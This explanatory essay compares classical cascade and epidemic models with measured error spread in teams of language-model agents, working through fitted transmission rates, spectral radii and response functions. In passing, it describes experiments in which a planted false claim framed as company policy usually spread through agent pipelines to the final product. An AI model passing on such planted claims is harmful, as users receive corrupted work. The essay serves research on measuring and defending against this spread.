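# Classical cascade models and the spread of failures among language-model agents

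## What the classical models assume about spreading

Cascade models describe mathematically how a state passes from one member of a network to another. The state may be an infection, a rumor, a new farming method or a failure in a power grid. Sociologists, epidemiologists and computer scientists built the best-known versions in the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries. These have a similar design, in which every member is in one of a few states, links show who can affect whom, and a handful of fixed parameters govern the changes.

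Researchers now also apply the classical cascade models to groups of AI agents. An agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that runs with its own instructions, reads messages, and produces messages or actions. Its context is all the text available to it when it produces an output. Many agents may be copies of one trained model, called the base model. Software frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT join agents into teams, where one agent's output becomes part of another's context, so a mistake can spread from one agent to another. Whether the classical models describe this spread depends on their assumptions, which are easy to miss because the formulas are so short.

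### A team of four agents

Suppose a planner, two workers and a reviewer are writing a proposal for a new warehouse. The planner misreads its documents and writes that the site handles 40,000 parcels a day, when the true figure is 4,000. Both workers receive the plan. One works out the staffing and the other the budget, and the reviewer sees only their two drafts.

The planner is the seed, the agent that holds the error at the start. An agent's contacts are the agents whose output it sees. Its degree, k, is the number of contacts it has, and m is the number of those contacts that have adopted the error. Each worker has one contact and the reviewer has two. The links run one way, since no agent sends output back to the planner.

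*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on errors in teams of agents, counts an agent as having adopted an error if its output entails the false claim, or if its conclusion would no longer hold if the claim were removed from its context. Mentions that reject the claim don't count. So the staffing worker can adopt the false figure without writing it down, because a request for 200 sorters makes sense only at 40,000 parcels a day. A reviewer that writes "40,000 cannot be right" has repeated the figure but not adopted it. Searching the messages for "40,000" would therefore misclassify both agents. A cascade is a chain of such adoptions, in which earlier adoptions cause later ones.

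### One chance per contact

In the independent cascade model, an agent that adopts gets only one chance to convert each reader that has not yet adopted. The attempt succeeds with a fixed probability p, regardless of what has happened before. The process stops when no new adopter has an attempt left to make. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) took the model from earlier work on word-of-mouth marketing.

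The response to several contacts follows in two steps. One adopting contact fails with probability 1 − p. The attempts are independent, so all m of them fail with probability (1 − p)^m, and the agent adopts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m.

The degree k does not appear. Two adopting contacts out of ten carry the same risk as two out of a hundred.

Kempe and colleagues prove their results about this model by flipping the coin for every link before the process begins. Flipping each coin at the moment of contact instead would make no difference. If the links that come up heads are called "live", the final adopters are exactly the agents that a path of live links joins to a seed. In the warehouse team with p = 0.5, the path through the staffing worker is live with probability 0.25, and so is the path through the budget worker. The reviewer avoids the false figure only if both paths fail, which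 happens with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, so it adopts the figure about 44 percent of the time.

Because all the coins can be flipped before the planner writes anything, the model leaves out any effect that the wording of the plan might have on how a failure spreads.

### Thresholds

An older family of models focuses on what makes the receiver act. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold: the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. Its example is a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and the riot grows one person at a time until everybody has joined. If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first window still breaks, but nobody follows and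 the riot ends with one rioter.

The two crowds are almost identical. Granovetter warns against inferring what individuals are like from what the group did, and his warning applies directly to agents. If an error spreads through one team but not another, an engineer learns very little from this about how gullible the agents are.

The example does not depend on that unusual ladder of thresholds. In general, the share of people acting in the next round equals the share whose thresholds are at or below the current level of participation, and one can repeat the calculation until participation stops changing. Granovetter did this for 100 people with normally distributed thresholds averaging 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. He could explain the jump mathematically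 but had no sociological explanation for it.

The linear threshold model of Kempe and colleagues puts this idea on a network. Each agent gives every contact a weight, and the weights add up to at most one. Each agent also draws a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and adopts once the total weight of its adopting contacts reaches that threshold. The random draw stands for the modeler's ignorance of the true thresholds. A uniform draw falls at or below any value x with probability x, so the chance of adoption is simply the total weight of the adopting contacts. If all k contacts have equal weight 1/k, that chance is

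m/k.

Equal weights of 1/k make adoption certain once all of an agent's contacts have adopted, which matters for small teams. Each warehouse worker's only contact is the planner, so both workers must adopt once the planner has, and then the reviewer must too. A modeler who wants workers that sometimes catch the mistake must use weights that add up to less than one. The difference from one is the chance that an agent never adopts, even after all its contacts have.

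Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, used a threshold rule in which an agent with k contacts adopts if the fraction that have adopted, m/k, is at least φ. Watts allowed φ to differ between agents, but each agent's probability of adopting jumps from 0 to 1 when m/k reaches its φ. An agent with at most 1/φ contacts adopts if just one of them has, and Watts called such agents vulnerable. In his main worked case, φ = 0.18, so agents with five contacts or fewer are vulnerable.

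On Watts's random networks, a very small seed can set off a large cascade only if the vulnerable agents form a connected cluster that covers a good part of the network. Adding links can therefore help a cascade by connecting a fragmented network, but with too many links, one adopter is a negligible share of any agent's contacts and the spread stops at the first step.

### Three curves for an agent with four contacts

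The table compares the three models for one agent with k = 4. It uses p = 0.25 for the independent cascade, equal weights of 0.25 for the linear threshold, and φ = 0.5 for the fixed fraction. Each entry is the probability that the agent has adopted once m of its contacts have.

| Adopting contacts (m) | Independent cascade | Linear threshold | Fixed fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
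| 2 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |

The independent cascade and the linear threshold both give an agent a 0.25 probability of adopting after one contact. Under the linear threshold, each further contact adds another 0.25. Under the independent cascade, each further contact adds less than the one before, because an earlier contact may already have led the agent to adopt. Under the fixed fraction, only the second contact changes the probability.

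If the agent has already held out against three of its four contacts and the fourth then adopts, the independent cascade model still gives a 0.25 chance of conversion, because past failures don't affect the next attempt. The linear threshold model gives a chance of 1, because holding out against three contacts shows only that the agent's threshold is above 0.75, and the fourth contact brings the total weight to 1. This large difference matters to anyone who relies on a reviewer that has rejected a claim three times.

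The models also differ in how they respond to the number of adopters when the fraction stays the same. If one agent has 2 adopters among 10 contacts and another has 20 among 100, the linear threshold model with equal weights gives 0.2 for both, and the fixed-fraction rule also treats them alike. The independent cascade with p = 0.1 gives 0.19 for the first agent and 0.88 for the second.

The name of the model matters less than how a person or agent responds as more of their contacts adopt. Kempe and colleagues also define general versions of both models, which allow almost any increasing response, and show how to convert either into the other. Researchers have mostly had to assume the shape of this response for people, but Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured it by asking an agent the same question many times.

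### Simple and complex contagion

Sociologists make a related distinction between simple and complex contagions. Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025), in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, call a contagion simple if exposure to a single infected contact can trigger it, as with a germ or an easy piece of news, and complex if adoption requires influence from several distinct contacts. The term "complex contagion" comes from Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, whose examples include risky social movements and unproven technologies.

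Which networks are dangerous depends on the type of contagion. Long ties, which link distant parts of a network, act as shortcuts for simple contagions. Centola and Macy found that as thresholds rise, long ties can slow the spread, because a single link provides only one exposure. Complex contagions depend more on wide bridges, where several links connect the same two regions.

That result depends on strict thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) gives the opposite practical advice for noisy decisions, which is to increase spread by adding long ties rather than links that close triangles among existing contacts. Language models usually produce their output with some randomness, so it would be rash to apply the strict-threshold result to them without testing it.

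The independent cascade is a simple contagion, since any single contact may be enough to cause adoption. Watts's rule can produce a simple or a complex contagion, depending on how many contacts an agent has. With φ = 0.5, an agent with two contacts needs one adopter, and an agent with ten needs five. The same error under this rule is therefore a simple contagion for the warehouse reviewer and a complex one for a manager that reads ten reports.

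### Recovery and epidemic models

In the models so far, an agent that has adopted stays that way, but epidemic models allow recovery. In the SIR model, each member is susceptible, infected or recovered. In every round, an infected member infects each susceptible contact with probability p, and then recovers with probability δ. A recovered member can neither catch the infection nor pass it on. In the SIS model, a recovered member becomes susceptible again. An agent that corrects the parcel count and never accepts the wrong one again behaves as in SIR. If it corrects the count in round three but accepts the wrong one again from a colleague in round five, SIS is the better match.

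Within a single round, m infected contacts convert a reader with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m, as in the independent cascade. Over several rounds this probability grows, because an infected contact makes a new attempt each round until it recovers. If nobody else converts the reader first, the chance that one infected contact eventually does is p/(p + δ − pδ). With p and δ both at 0.25, that is 0.57, more than double the chance in one round. With δ = 1, every infected member gets exactly one round, so the chance equals p and SIR reaches the same agents as the independent cascade.

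For a large population in which everyone can meet everyone, the equations are short. Write S, I and R for the shares susceptible, infected and recovered. Let β be the rate at which one infected member infects others when all the rest are susceptible, and let δ now be the rate of recovery. SIR is then

dS/dt = −βSI, dI/dt = βSI − δI, dR/dt = δI,

and SIS is dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − δI. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so the infection grows if β exceeds δ. The ratio β/δ is the basic reproduction number, which Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, define as the expected number of secondary infections from one infected individual in an otherwise susceptible population. Above one the infection takes off, and below one it dies out.

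An SIR outbreak eventually dies out, but an SIS infection with β above δ settles with a share 1 − δ/β of the population infected. With β = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, that share is three quarters, even though every member keeps recovering.

Threshold models can also allow agents to abandon what they have adopted. Kempe and colleagues describe a version in which each agent draws a new threshold at every step, so it may adopt in one step and drop out in the next.

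### Six assumptions

Between them these models rest on six assumptions that experiments with language-model agents can check.

1. Transmission does not depend on content. The probability p belongs to a link, and a threshold belongs to an agent. Neither depends on whether the false claim is a parcel count or a street name, or on how confidently the planner stated it.
2. Exposures combine by a fixed rule. Each model commits in advance to one curve, such as 1 − (1 − p)^m, m/k or a step, and uses it throughout the network.
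3. The thing that spreads does not change. Whatever reaches the reviewer is the planner's error. In practice a worker may turn "40,000 parcels a day" into "roughly ten times our present volume", which is a different claim and perhaps a harder one to catch.
4. Adoption is permanent, or it ends at a constant rate. In SIR and SIS the chance of recovery is the same in the first round as in the tenth, and the same whether an agent's contacts repeat the error or dispute it.
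5. Failures arise only at seeds or through contacts. Kempe and colleagues write this into their general threshold model as a condition: with no adopting contacts, the probability of adoption is zero.
6. The network and the rule together determine the outcome, apart from chance. Once a modeler has the links, the rule with its parameters, and the seeds, nothing else may shift the odds. The order in which messages arrive is irrelevant, and so is the agent's job title.

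The inventors of these models knew about some of the weak points. Granovetter thought a person's threshold reflects the costs and benefits of one particular situation, so it can change from one riot to the next. He claimed only that it often stays constant while that situation plays out. On his view, then, we can't assume without checking that a threshold measured on one kind of error applies to another.

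He also discussed the case in which nothing spreads, using an example from Max Weber. When rain starts, people all along the street put up their umbrellas. An observer timing them could mistake this for a wave of imitation, though the rain accounts for nearly all of it. Similarly, if both warehouse workers run on the same base model and misread the same table in the same way, they will make the same mistake even if no message passes between them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A cascade model fitted to the record would still return some positive value of p.

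### Fitting, predicting and ranking

A cascade model can be useful even if its assumptions are false, but how much the false assumptions matter depends on what the model is used for. People often confuse three uses: fitting, predicting and ranking starting points. Fitting means choosing the parameters after seeing how an error spread, so that the model's curve lies close to the observed one. Predicting means fixing the parameters first and then getting the right answer for a team, claim or network that wasn't used to choose them. Ranking starting points means identifying the agents from which an error would spread furthest, even if the model gets the size of the spread wrong.

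Fitting is the easiest of these and is sometimes trivial. Granovetter pointed out that one can assign everyone a threshold from the order in which they adopted, so the fourth person to adopt gets a threshold of three. This procedure, which he called "tautological", reproduces any sequence of adoptions, including the umbrellas.

Even when models are fitted properly, two with different spreading rules can match the same data and disagree about whether a larger team is riskier. Suppose someone runs the warehouse team 100 times, and each worker adopts the false figure in 50 runs and the reviewer in 44. An independent cascade with p = 0.5 matches these totals. So does a linear threshold model in which each worker gives the planner a weight of 0.5 and the reviewer gives each worker a weight of 0.44. If the team gains two more workers, the reviewer's risk rises to 68 percent in the independent cascade,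 because the false figure now has four routes to the reviewer. The linear threshold model doesn't allow four weights of 0.44, because they add up to more than one. If the reviewer instead spreads its original total weight over the four workers, its risk stays at 44 percent.

Records of which agents adopted in each run would help distinguish the two models. Among runs in which both workers adopted, the independent cascade model implies that the reviewer also adopts 75 percent of the time, while the linear threshold model implies 88 percent. A single curve of total adoptions over time lacks this information because it has been averaged out.

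Granovetter also reports a test of the threshold model's predictions by David Dozier, who had data on when women in 23 Korean villages took up family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how a woman's threshold depended on her characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model did worse than ordinary regression when the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, with many predictions close to the true outcome. Granovetter cautions that some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the period under study, which somewhat weakens the result. Still, predicting adoption in villages that were not used to fit the model is the right kind of test, and fitting a curve to known outcomes is no substitute.

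In the enlarged warehouse team, the two models' results for the reviewer differ by 24 percentage points, yet both rank the planner as the worst place for an error to start. Kempe and colleagues found something similar in simulations on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. They compared the linear threshold model with an independent cascade in which each link into an agent succeeds with probability 1/k, as in the table above. Cascades were about 25 percent smaller in the independent cascade model, but the results otherwise looked alike, even in which physicists had more or less influence than their number of links suggested.

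Then they gave every link the same probability of 10 percent. The first well-chosen seed now reached almost a quarter of the network, including most of the other well-connected physicists, so adding those physicists as seeds gained next to nothing. Beyond 12 seeds, physicists picked at random did better than those picked for having the most links or the most central position, although random picks had done poorly under the linear threshold model. The best simple way to choose seeds on the same network therefore depended on the rule for spreading. The researchers chose the influence parameters for these simulations themselves, so the results cannot show which rule real influence follows.

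## An independent cascade model fitted to working teams of agents

*From Spark to Fire*, by Xie and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence that a cascade model can describe spreading in a team of language-model agents, because it estimates the model's parameters from the agents' outputs. The model represents the team as a network with two probabilities, one for passing something along a link and one for dropping it again. Its curves are close to the observed ones in four kinds of network.

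### From messages to a network

Xie and colleagues worked out the links in ready-made software frameworks from what each framework places in an agent's context. In AutoGen, all agents read one shared conversation, so every agent is linked to every other, forming a mesh. In CrewAI, a manager talks to each worker and the workers don't read each other, which gives a star with the manager as its hub. LangChain passes work down a fixed line of agents, called a chain. These labels are approximate, because later agents in the LangChain and MetaGPT pipelines read the accumulated output of the earlier stages. The reviewer at the end of a four-agent "chain" therefore has three contacts instead of one.

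The researchers track one planted item in each run. In the framework runs, the first agent's instructions contain the item, a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that has moved. An agent counts as an adopter if it carries the notice forward in its output, the shared context or a later piece of work.

However, the researchers fitted the model using something simpler, a random codeword with no meaning for the task. They counted an agent as infected once the exact codeword appeared in its output. Copying a codeword doesn't commit an agent to anything, so the fitted numbers measure repetition, and applying them to the adoption of a false claim requires a further argument.

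The codeword does have the advantage that two agents won't produce the same random string by coincidence, so if it appears in a second agent's output, a message must have carried it there. Wrong answers are harder to trace. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured how often an agent in a debate switched to the answer of a misinformed peer it disagreed with. For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on one set of questions, the rate was 0.32, compared with 0.39 for switching to an uninformed peer, and the error ranges were wide and overlapping. The comparison suggests that 0.32 should not be read as the transmission probability of misinformation.

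### The update rule

Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i holds the item in round t. Let a_ij be 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages, and 0 otherwise. An agent that holds the item converts each of its readers with probability β in one round, where β is the p of the independent cascade. Since agent j holds the item with probability s_j(t), its chance of converting agent i is βa_ij s_j(t).

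The attempts are independent, so they all fail with probability

∏_j (1 − βa_ij s_j(t)),

and at least one succeeds with probability one minus this product. That is the familiar 1 − (1 − p)^m, adjusted for uncertainty about which contacts have adopted. Success matters only if agent i doesn't already hold the item, which has probability 1 − s_i(t). An agent that does hold it keeps it with probability 1 − δ. Adding the two routes gives

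s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))[1 − ∏_j (1 − βa_ij s_j(t))].

This model is closer to the SIS epidemic model than to the independent cascade, because adopters keep trying to pass the item on every round and an agent that drops the item can pick it up again.

The rule also multiplies the probabilities for different agents as if their states were independent, which physicists call a mean-field approximation. Suppose β is 1, δ is 0, and agent B reads only agent A, which holds the item in half of all runs. B then adopts the item in exactly the runs where A holds it, so B's true probability of holding it stays at 0.5. The update rule gives 0.5 after one round, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, because it doesn't account for A lacking the item whenever B lacks it.

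### The growth condition

While few agents hold the item, every s is small, and products of two small numbers are smaller still. Dropping them leaves

s_i(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ)s_i(t) + β Σ_j a_ij s_j(t).

Each agent keeps most of its own probability and adds β times the sum of its contacts' probabilities. Whether the total grows depends on how strongly the network multiplies these sums. The spectral radius of the matrix A = (a_ij), written ρ(A), measures this.

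One can find the spectral radius, ρ(A), of a small network by hand by giving every agent a positive number, then replacing each number with the sum of its contacts' numbers. If every number grows by the same factor, that factor is the spectral radius. In a star where a hub and each of four workers read each other, suppose the hub starts with 2 and each worker with 1. The hub's new number is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 and each worker's is 2, so ρ(A) = 2. In a mesh of five agents, if everyone starts with 1, each then gets 4, so ρ(A) = 4.

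In the early phase, each round multiplies this pattern by 1 − δ + βρ(A). The item therefore spreads if

βρ(A) > δ.

With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, βρ(A) is 0.2 for the star, so the item dies out, and 0.4 for the mesh, so it spreads. Dividing βρ(A) by δ gives a risk ratio that works much like a reproduction number, with a threshold of one.

The mesh is riskier here only because β stays the same as links are added. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) analyzes a related model and proves that density does not affect the threshold if each sender divides a fixed amount of influence among its readers, because extra readers then weaken each of the sender's links in proportion. The threshold is also not sharp in small groups. In the paper's simulations of 32 agents, a run counted as an outbreak if at least seven agents came to hold the claim. In one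 series, outbreaks occurred in 4.6 percent of runs at a predicted reproduction number of 0.64 and in 19.6 percent at 1.20.

### The fits

Xie and colleagues ran five agents for five rounds, 20 times in each of four networks: a star, a one-way chain, a chain with some randomly placed return links, and a full mesh. They searched for the β and δ between 0 and 1 that brought the predicted share of infected agents closest to the observed share. They also fitted a Poisson form, which replaces the expression in square brackets with 1 − exp(−β Σ_j a_ij s_j(t)). The spectral radii in the table can be calculated from each network's links, and the last two columns are for the Poisson form.

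| Network | ρ(A) | β | δ | Mean squared error | Final share infected | β, Poisson | Error, Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.670 | 0.000 | 0.0008 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.0010 |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.920 | 0.005 | 0.0008 | 0.920 | 1.000 | 0.0174 |
| Chain with return links | 0 to 1.73 | 0.850 | 0.020 | 0.0045 | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.0104 |
| Full mesh | 4 | 0.370 | 0.025 | 0.0016 | 0.982 | 0.390 | 0.0018 |

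An error of 0.0008 means the curve typically misses by about 3 percentage points, and the worst product-form fit misses by about 7. The model therefore describes curves already observed well.

The test was easy to pass, though. The first round's share sets the starting state, so the two parameters have to match only four points per curve. The researchers also scored each pair of parameters on the curve it was fitted to, and the fitting procedure sets no runs aside to test a prediction.

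The fitting procedure also starts every agent at the average share observed after the first round, rather than placing the codeword at the seed. Suppose the first two agents in a five-agent chain hold the codeword at that point. The model then starts all five at 0.4, so the last agent has a 40 percent chance of holding a codeword that can't have reached it yet. The first agent does hold the codeword, but its probability in the model can never rise above 0.4 because it reads no other agent. So the fitted β doesn't measure only what happens on one link, and the fit doesn't show which seed is most dangerous.

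The study's design also partly explains the low values of δ. Once all five agents in a run held the codeword, the researchers counted them as infected in every remaining round, so no later loss could appear in the data. Agents also have little reason to correct a meaningless tag, though they might correct a false sales figure.

Most of the product form's apparent advantage over the Poisson form comes from the limits of the search. The search capped β at 1, so under the Poisson form one certain adopter can convert a reader with probability at most 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. Matching a probability of 0.92 would take a β of about 2.5. Three of the four Poisson fits ended at the cap. The fourth, for the mesh, did not, and there the two forms have almost equal errors. Both forms assume that contacts act independently, and the researchers did not fit a threshold model for comparison.

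### One link, four probabilities

If β were a property of the link, it should not fall from 0.92 to 0.37 when the same kind of agent moves from a chain to a mesh. Using the chain's β to predict the first steps in a mesh would greatly overestimate the spread. Adding return links to the chain lowered the observed final share from 0.920 to 0.823, even though extra links can never reduce the spread in this model when β and δ are fixed. The difference is about half an agent per run, which could be chance with only 20 runs. The fit accounted for the drop by lowering β.

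In the same paper's attack experiments, a false claim inserted into a message usually reached the final product if it was presented as company policy, but usually did not if it was stated plainly.

Niu and colleagues measured the first step of spreading more directly, and found the stability that Xie and colleagues did not. They connected six copies of xAI's grok-4.3 in a ring with two contacts per agent, a denser network with four, and a full mesh with five. On each of 36 invented two-choice tasks, they planted a false answer in one agent. That agent converted an average of 0.667, 1.333 and 1.667 others, which is one third of its contacts in every network. An independent cascade requires this constant rate, while in a linear threshold model with equal weights, the chance of conversion would fall from one half to one quarter to one fifth.

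They also let 12 of the tasks run until the cascades ended, which makes it possible to test a prediction, as the fits did not. With p = 1/3 taken from the first step, an independent cascade should eventually convert 20 percent of the other agents in the ring, 55 percent in the denser network and 69 percent in the mesh. The measured shares were 20, 33 and 33 percent, so the prediction is right for the ring and much too high for the other two. Agents in a ring seldom face two separate adopters, while agents in the denser networks often do, so the overestimates most likely come from the way the model combines contacts. However, 12 tasks are very few, and their first-step rate may not have been exactly one third. The 33 percent in the mesh would also appear if every copy of grok-4.3 was fooled in a third of the tasks and none was fooled in the rest, in which case the attempts would not be independent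 at all.

### Where the growth condition fails

The one-way chain shows that the spectral radius can fail as a warning sign. Its first agent reads nobody, so if we repeatedly replace each agent's number with the sum of its contacts' numbers, the first agent's number becomes zero, then the second's, and soon all of them. The spectral radius is therefore zero. The condition predicts that the codeword will take off only if the spectral radius exceeds 0.005, yet the codeword reached 92 percent of the agents.

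The condition describes growth over many rounds, as an item keeps circulating. Nothing circulates in a one-way chain, but a single pass is enough to infect every agent. The same is true of any pipeline that never sends work back, including the warehouse team with its planner, two workers and reviewer.

Parks and Alharthi (2026) found a similar reversal in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*. They had copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, update a set of values over 12 steps, with 100 runs per network. The spectral radius of a related matrix, which adds up influence along paths of every length, was 1 for a chain and 10 for both a star and a mesh, so the chain should have been the most stable. But the chain built up the largest total error, 2,094 against 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star.

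Parks and Alharthi's explanation is that each agent adds small mistakes of its own, which a chain passes on and the other networks average out. If so, much of the damage came from errors that agents did not pick up from a contact, and no value of β can represent those. They call their work a case study, and a ranking of three networks on one task can't establish a general rule.

Where the spectral radius isn't zero, the problem is the recovery rate, δ. The star's fitted δ is 0, so its risk ratio has no finite value. For the mesh, the ratio is 59 under the product form and 78 under the Poisson form, although the two curves fit almost equally well. A tiny change in an almost unmeasurable δ therefore shifts the estimated risk by a third. *Contagion Networks* (2026), a paper on how evaluators' preferences spread among agents, has a similar problem. Its matrix gives each agent an influence of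 one on itself, so any positive influence between agents in its fully connected network pushes the spectral radius above one.

Xie and colleagues treat β and δ as summaries of a whole team that reflect roles, tasks and changes over time only indirectly. They call their ratio a heuristic, "not a deployment guarantee or calibrated risk predictor". On that reading, a β that changes with the network doesn't contradict the model. The model is useful for separating three things an engineer might change: who reads whom, how readily agents take up a claim, and how often they drop it.

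Their own defense works on the last two by checking the claims in each message and sending false ones back for correction. In tests, it kept the planted claim out of the final product in 89 to 94 percent of runs, depending on how strict the checks were, compared with 32 percent when agents only reviewed their own messages. But blocking false messages should help under any cascade model, so its success isn't evidence for the mean-field model. Because β has to be refitted for every network, engineers can't use it to choose which network to build.

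### Managers and workers

In the framework runs, the outdated notice reached all agents in MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Camel, and an average of 89.2 percent of them in LangChain. Some of these teams had a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread. In chains the share of agents that had adopted the notice rose step by step, in stars it jumped once the hub had adopted it, and in meshes nearly all agents had adopted it within three steps.

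These shapes fit the model, but they also fit almost any other model in which agents tend to believe what they read. The teams had only three or four members. When every agent adopts in every run, the data cannot distinguish a high transmission probability from a very high one, or an independent cascade from many threshold rules.

Results varied more with the choice of seed. In LangGraph, where a supervisor directs the workers, an error planted in the supervisor infected 100 percent, while one planted in a worker infected 9.7 percent. In CrewAI the figures were 100 and 15.9 percent. Xie and colleagues explain the difference with the eigenvector associated with the spectral radius, in which the hub has the largest entry. This correctly ranks the hub first, but so does counting each agent's contacts.

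The sizes don't match, because with three workers the pattern gives the hub a number only 1.7 times that of a worker, while the observed infection rates differ by factors of 10.3 and 6.3. Applying the star's fitted β for codewords to errors doesn't match the observations any better. At 0.67 in both directions, a worker would have a 67 percent chance of converting its manager in one round and a 96 percent chance within three, and the manager would then pass the error on to everyone else. Evidently errors travel down from the manager much more easily than up to it.

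Threshold models make errors spread more easily from manager to worker than from worker to manager, without any extra parameter. The manager is each worker's only contact, so with equal weights an error in the manager always reaches every worker. The manager has three contacts, so one mistaken worker persuades it only a third of the time under the linear threshold model, and never under a rule that requires half of them. The observed rates are closer to these figures than to 67 percent. But the linear threshold model fits the meshes poorly. Among three agents that all read each other, it predicts that neither unseeded agent will adopt the notice in a quarter of runs, whereas every agent in AutoGen and Camel adopted it.

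Roles may explain the asymmetry just as well. CrewAI's manager issues instructions that workers follow, and it checks the work they send back. A manager may reject one worker's error because two others disagree, or because checking is its job. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment has to vary how many of an agent's contacts have adopted the error while keeping that agent's role the same.

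## How the effects of several contacts combine

Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the same role to separate the effect of an agent's contacts from that of its role. Their agents share social media posts instead of writing reports, but the experiment is an unusually complete measurement of how a language model responds when m of its k contacts have adopted something.

### Two numbers in a prompt

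Every agent in the study runs on mistral:7b, a small open model. The prompt describes the agent as a social media user that tries to maximize engagement, then gives the text of a post and how many of the peers it follows support the post, for instance 2 out of 10. The agent must answer YES or NO to whether it reshares the post, so adoption here means resharing. It sees no messages from its contacts, doesn't know who they are, and has no memory of its earlier decisions.

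The response function f(m,k) is the probability of a YES in one such query. Baumann and Starnini estimated it for four political posts, asking the same question 200 times for each combination of m and k, which keeps the standard error to at most 0.035. They tested 147 values of k between 1 and 155. If the model declined to take a position five times in a row, they picked YES or NO at random.

For every post, f was close to zero when only a small fraction of the contacts had shared it and close to one when all of them had. It usually rose gradually in between. For agents with many contacts, f sometimes fell slightly as m grew, which should not happen under any of the classical rules.

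### Deciding again after each new sharer

The researchers then ran full simulations, with 1,000 agents on a network and a random fraction of them as seeds. Sharing is permanent, and an agent that has not yet shared the post decides whether to share it each time another of its contacts does. If three contacts share in the same round, the agent goes through the three new counts one at a time and stops if it says YES.

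An agent with m sharing contacts has therefore failed to share only if it declined at every count from 1 to m. The queries are independent, so those probabilities multiply, and the chance that it has shared by then is

F(m,k) = 1 − [1 − f(1,k)][1 − f(2,k)] … [1 − f(m,k)].

Baumann and Starnini use the term "effective response", F, for the probability that an agent has said YES at least once by the time m of its contacts have shared. Suppose an agent with three contacts says YES with probability f = 0.1 after the first shares, 0.3 after the second and 0.6 after the third. It declines all three times with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.25, so it shares about 75 percent of the time, even though no single decision had more than a 60 percent chance of a YES. F can't fall as m grows, even where f does.

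This process is equivalent to a threshold model. Imagine that each agent draws a hidden threshold in advance, with probability F(m,k) that the threshold is m or lower, and shares once that many contacts have shared. The chance that it shares at count m, given that it hasn't done so before, is

[F(m,k) − F(m−1,k)] / [1 − F(m−1,k)],

which works out to exactly f(m,k). An agent without memory can't be storing a threshold between queries, yet a modeler who assumes one would predict the same cascades. The equivalence also means that the order in which agents decide doesn't affect the distribution of final outcomes.

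### Testing the classical rules

The last formula lets us write each classical model as a condition on f. Baumann and Starnini reject rules that use only the fraction or only the number of sharing contacts. The following comparison with the independent cascade and linear threshold models is not in their paper, but it uses only their formula and measurements.

In the independent cascade model, F = 1 − (1 − p)^m. Each further contact multiplies the chance of remaining unaffected by 1 − p, so f equals p for every m and k.

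In the linear threshold model with equal weights, F = m/k. Substituting this gives

f = (1/k) / [1 − (m−1)/k] = 1/(k − m + 1).

An agent with four contacts would say YES with probability 1/4, then 1/3, then 1/2, then 1.

Under a fixed-fraction rule, f jumps from 0 to 1 once m/k reaches φ, so f is the same for 2 of 10 contacts as for 20 of 100.

| | f at 2 of 10 | f at 20 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent cascade | p | p |
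| Linear threshold, equal weights | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| Fixed fraction | 0 or 1 | the same as at 2 of 10 |
| Measured, four posts | at most 0.01 | 0.20 to 0.94 |

All three rules fail. The independent cascade fails for every value of p, because the two measured values would have to be equal. The failure is even clearer for the post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", where f was 0.82 when one of three contacts shared the post and at most 0.01 when two of ten did.

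The linear threshold model predicts that f at 2 of 10 is at least as large as f at 20 of 100, but in the measurements it was smaller for all four posts. Every model in which agents draw their threshold fractions from one distribution, whatever its shape, makes the same wrong prediction. The second sharer among ten contacts takes an agent from 10 to 20 percent, while the twentieth among a hundred takes it only from 19 to 20 percent. An agent that doesn't share anywhere in the wider range also doesn't share in its last part, so the chance of sharing can't be smaller for the wider range. Letting φ differ between agents, as Watts did, doesn't fix this unless φ also depends on how many contacts an agent has.

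The conclusion is the same if a single query gives the whole classical response at once instead of the chance at the latest step, as one might argue it should because the agents have no memory. The linear threshold model would give 0.2 in both cases, and the fixed fraction would still give two equal values. For the independent cascade, a probability of at most 0.01 after two contacts would imply at most about 0.10 after twenty.

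A rule based on the number of sharing contacts does no better. The next table shows how many contacts must share before a YES becomes more likely than a NO, both as a fraction and as a number.

| Contacts (k) | Fraction needed, across the four posts | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28 to 0.34 | about 6 to 7 |
| 50 | 0.18 to 0.29 | 9 to 15 |
| 152 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 12 to 18 |

As k rises more than sevenfold, the number needed roughly doubles or triples, and the fraction needed falls by about two thirds. Mistral:7b's response therefore lies between a count rule and a fraction rule.

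### From one agent to a network

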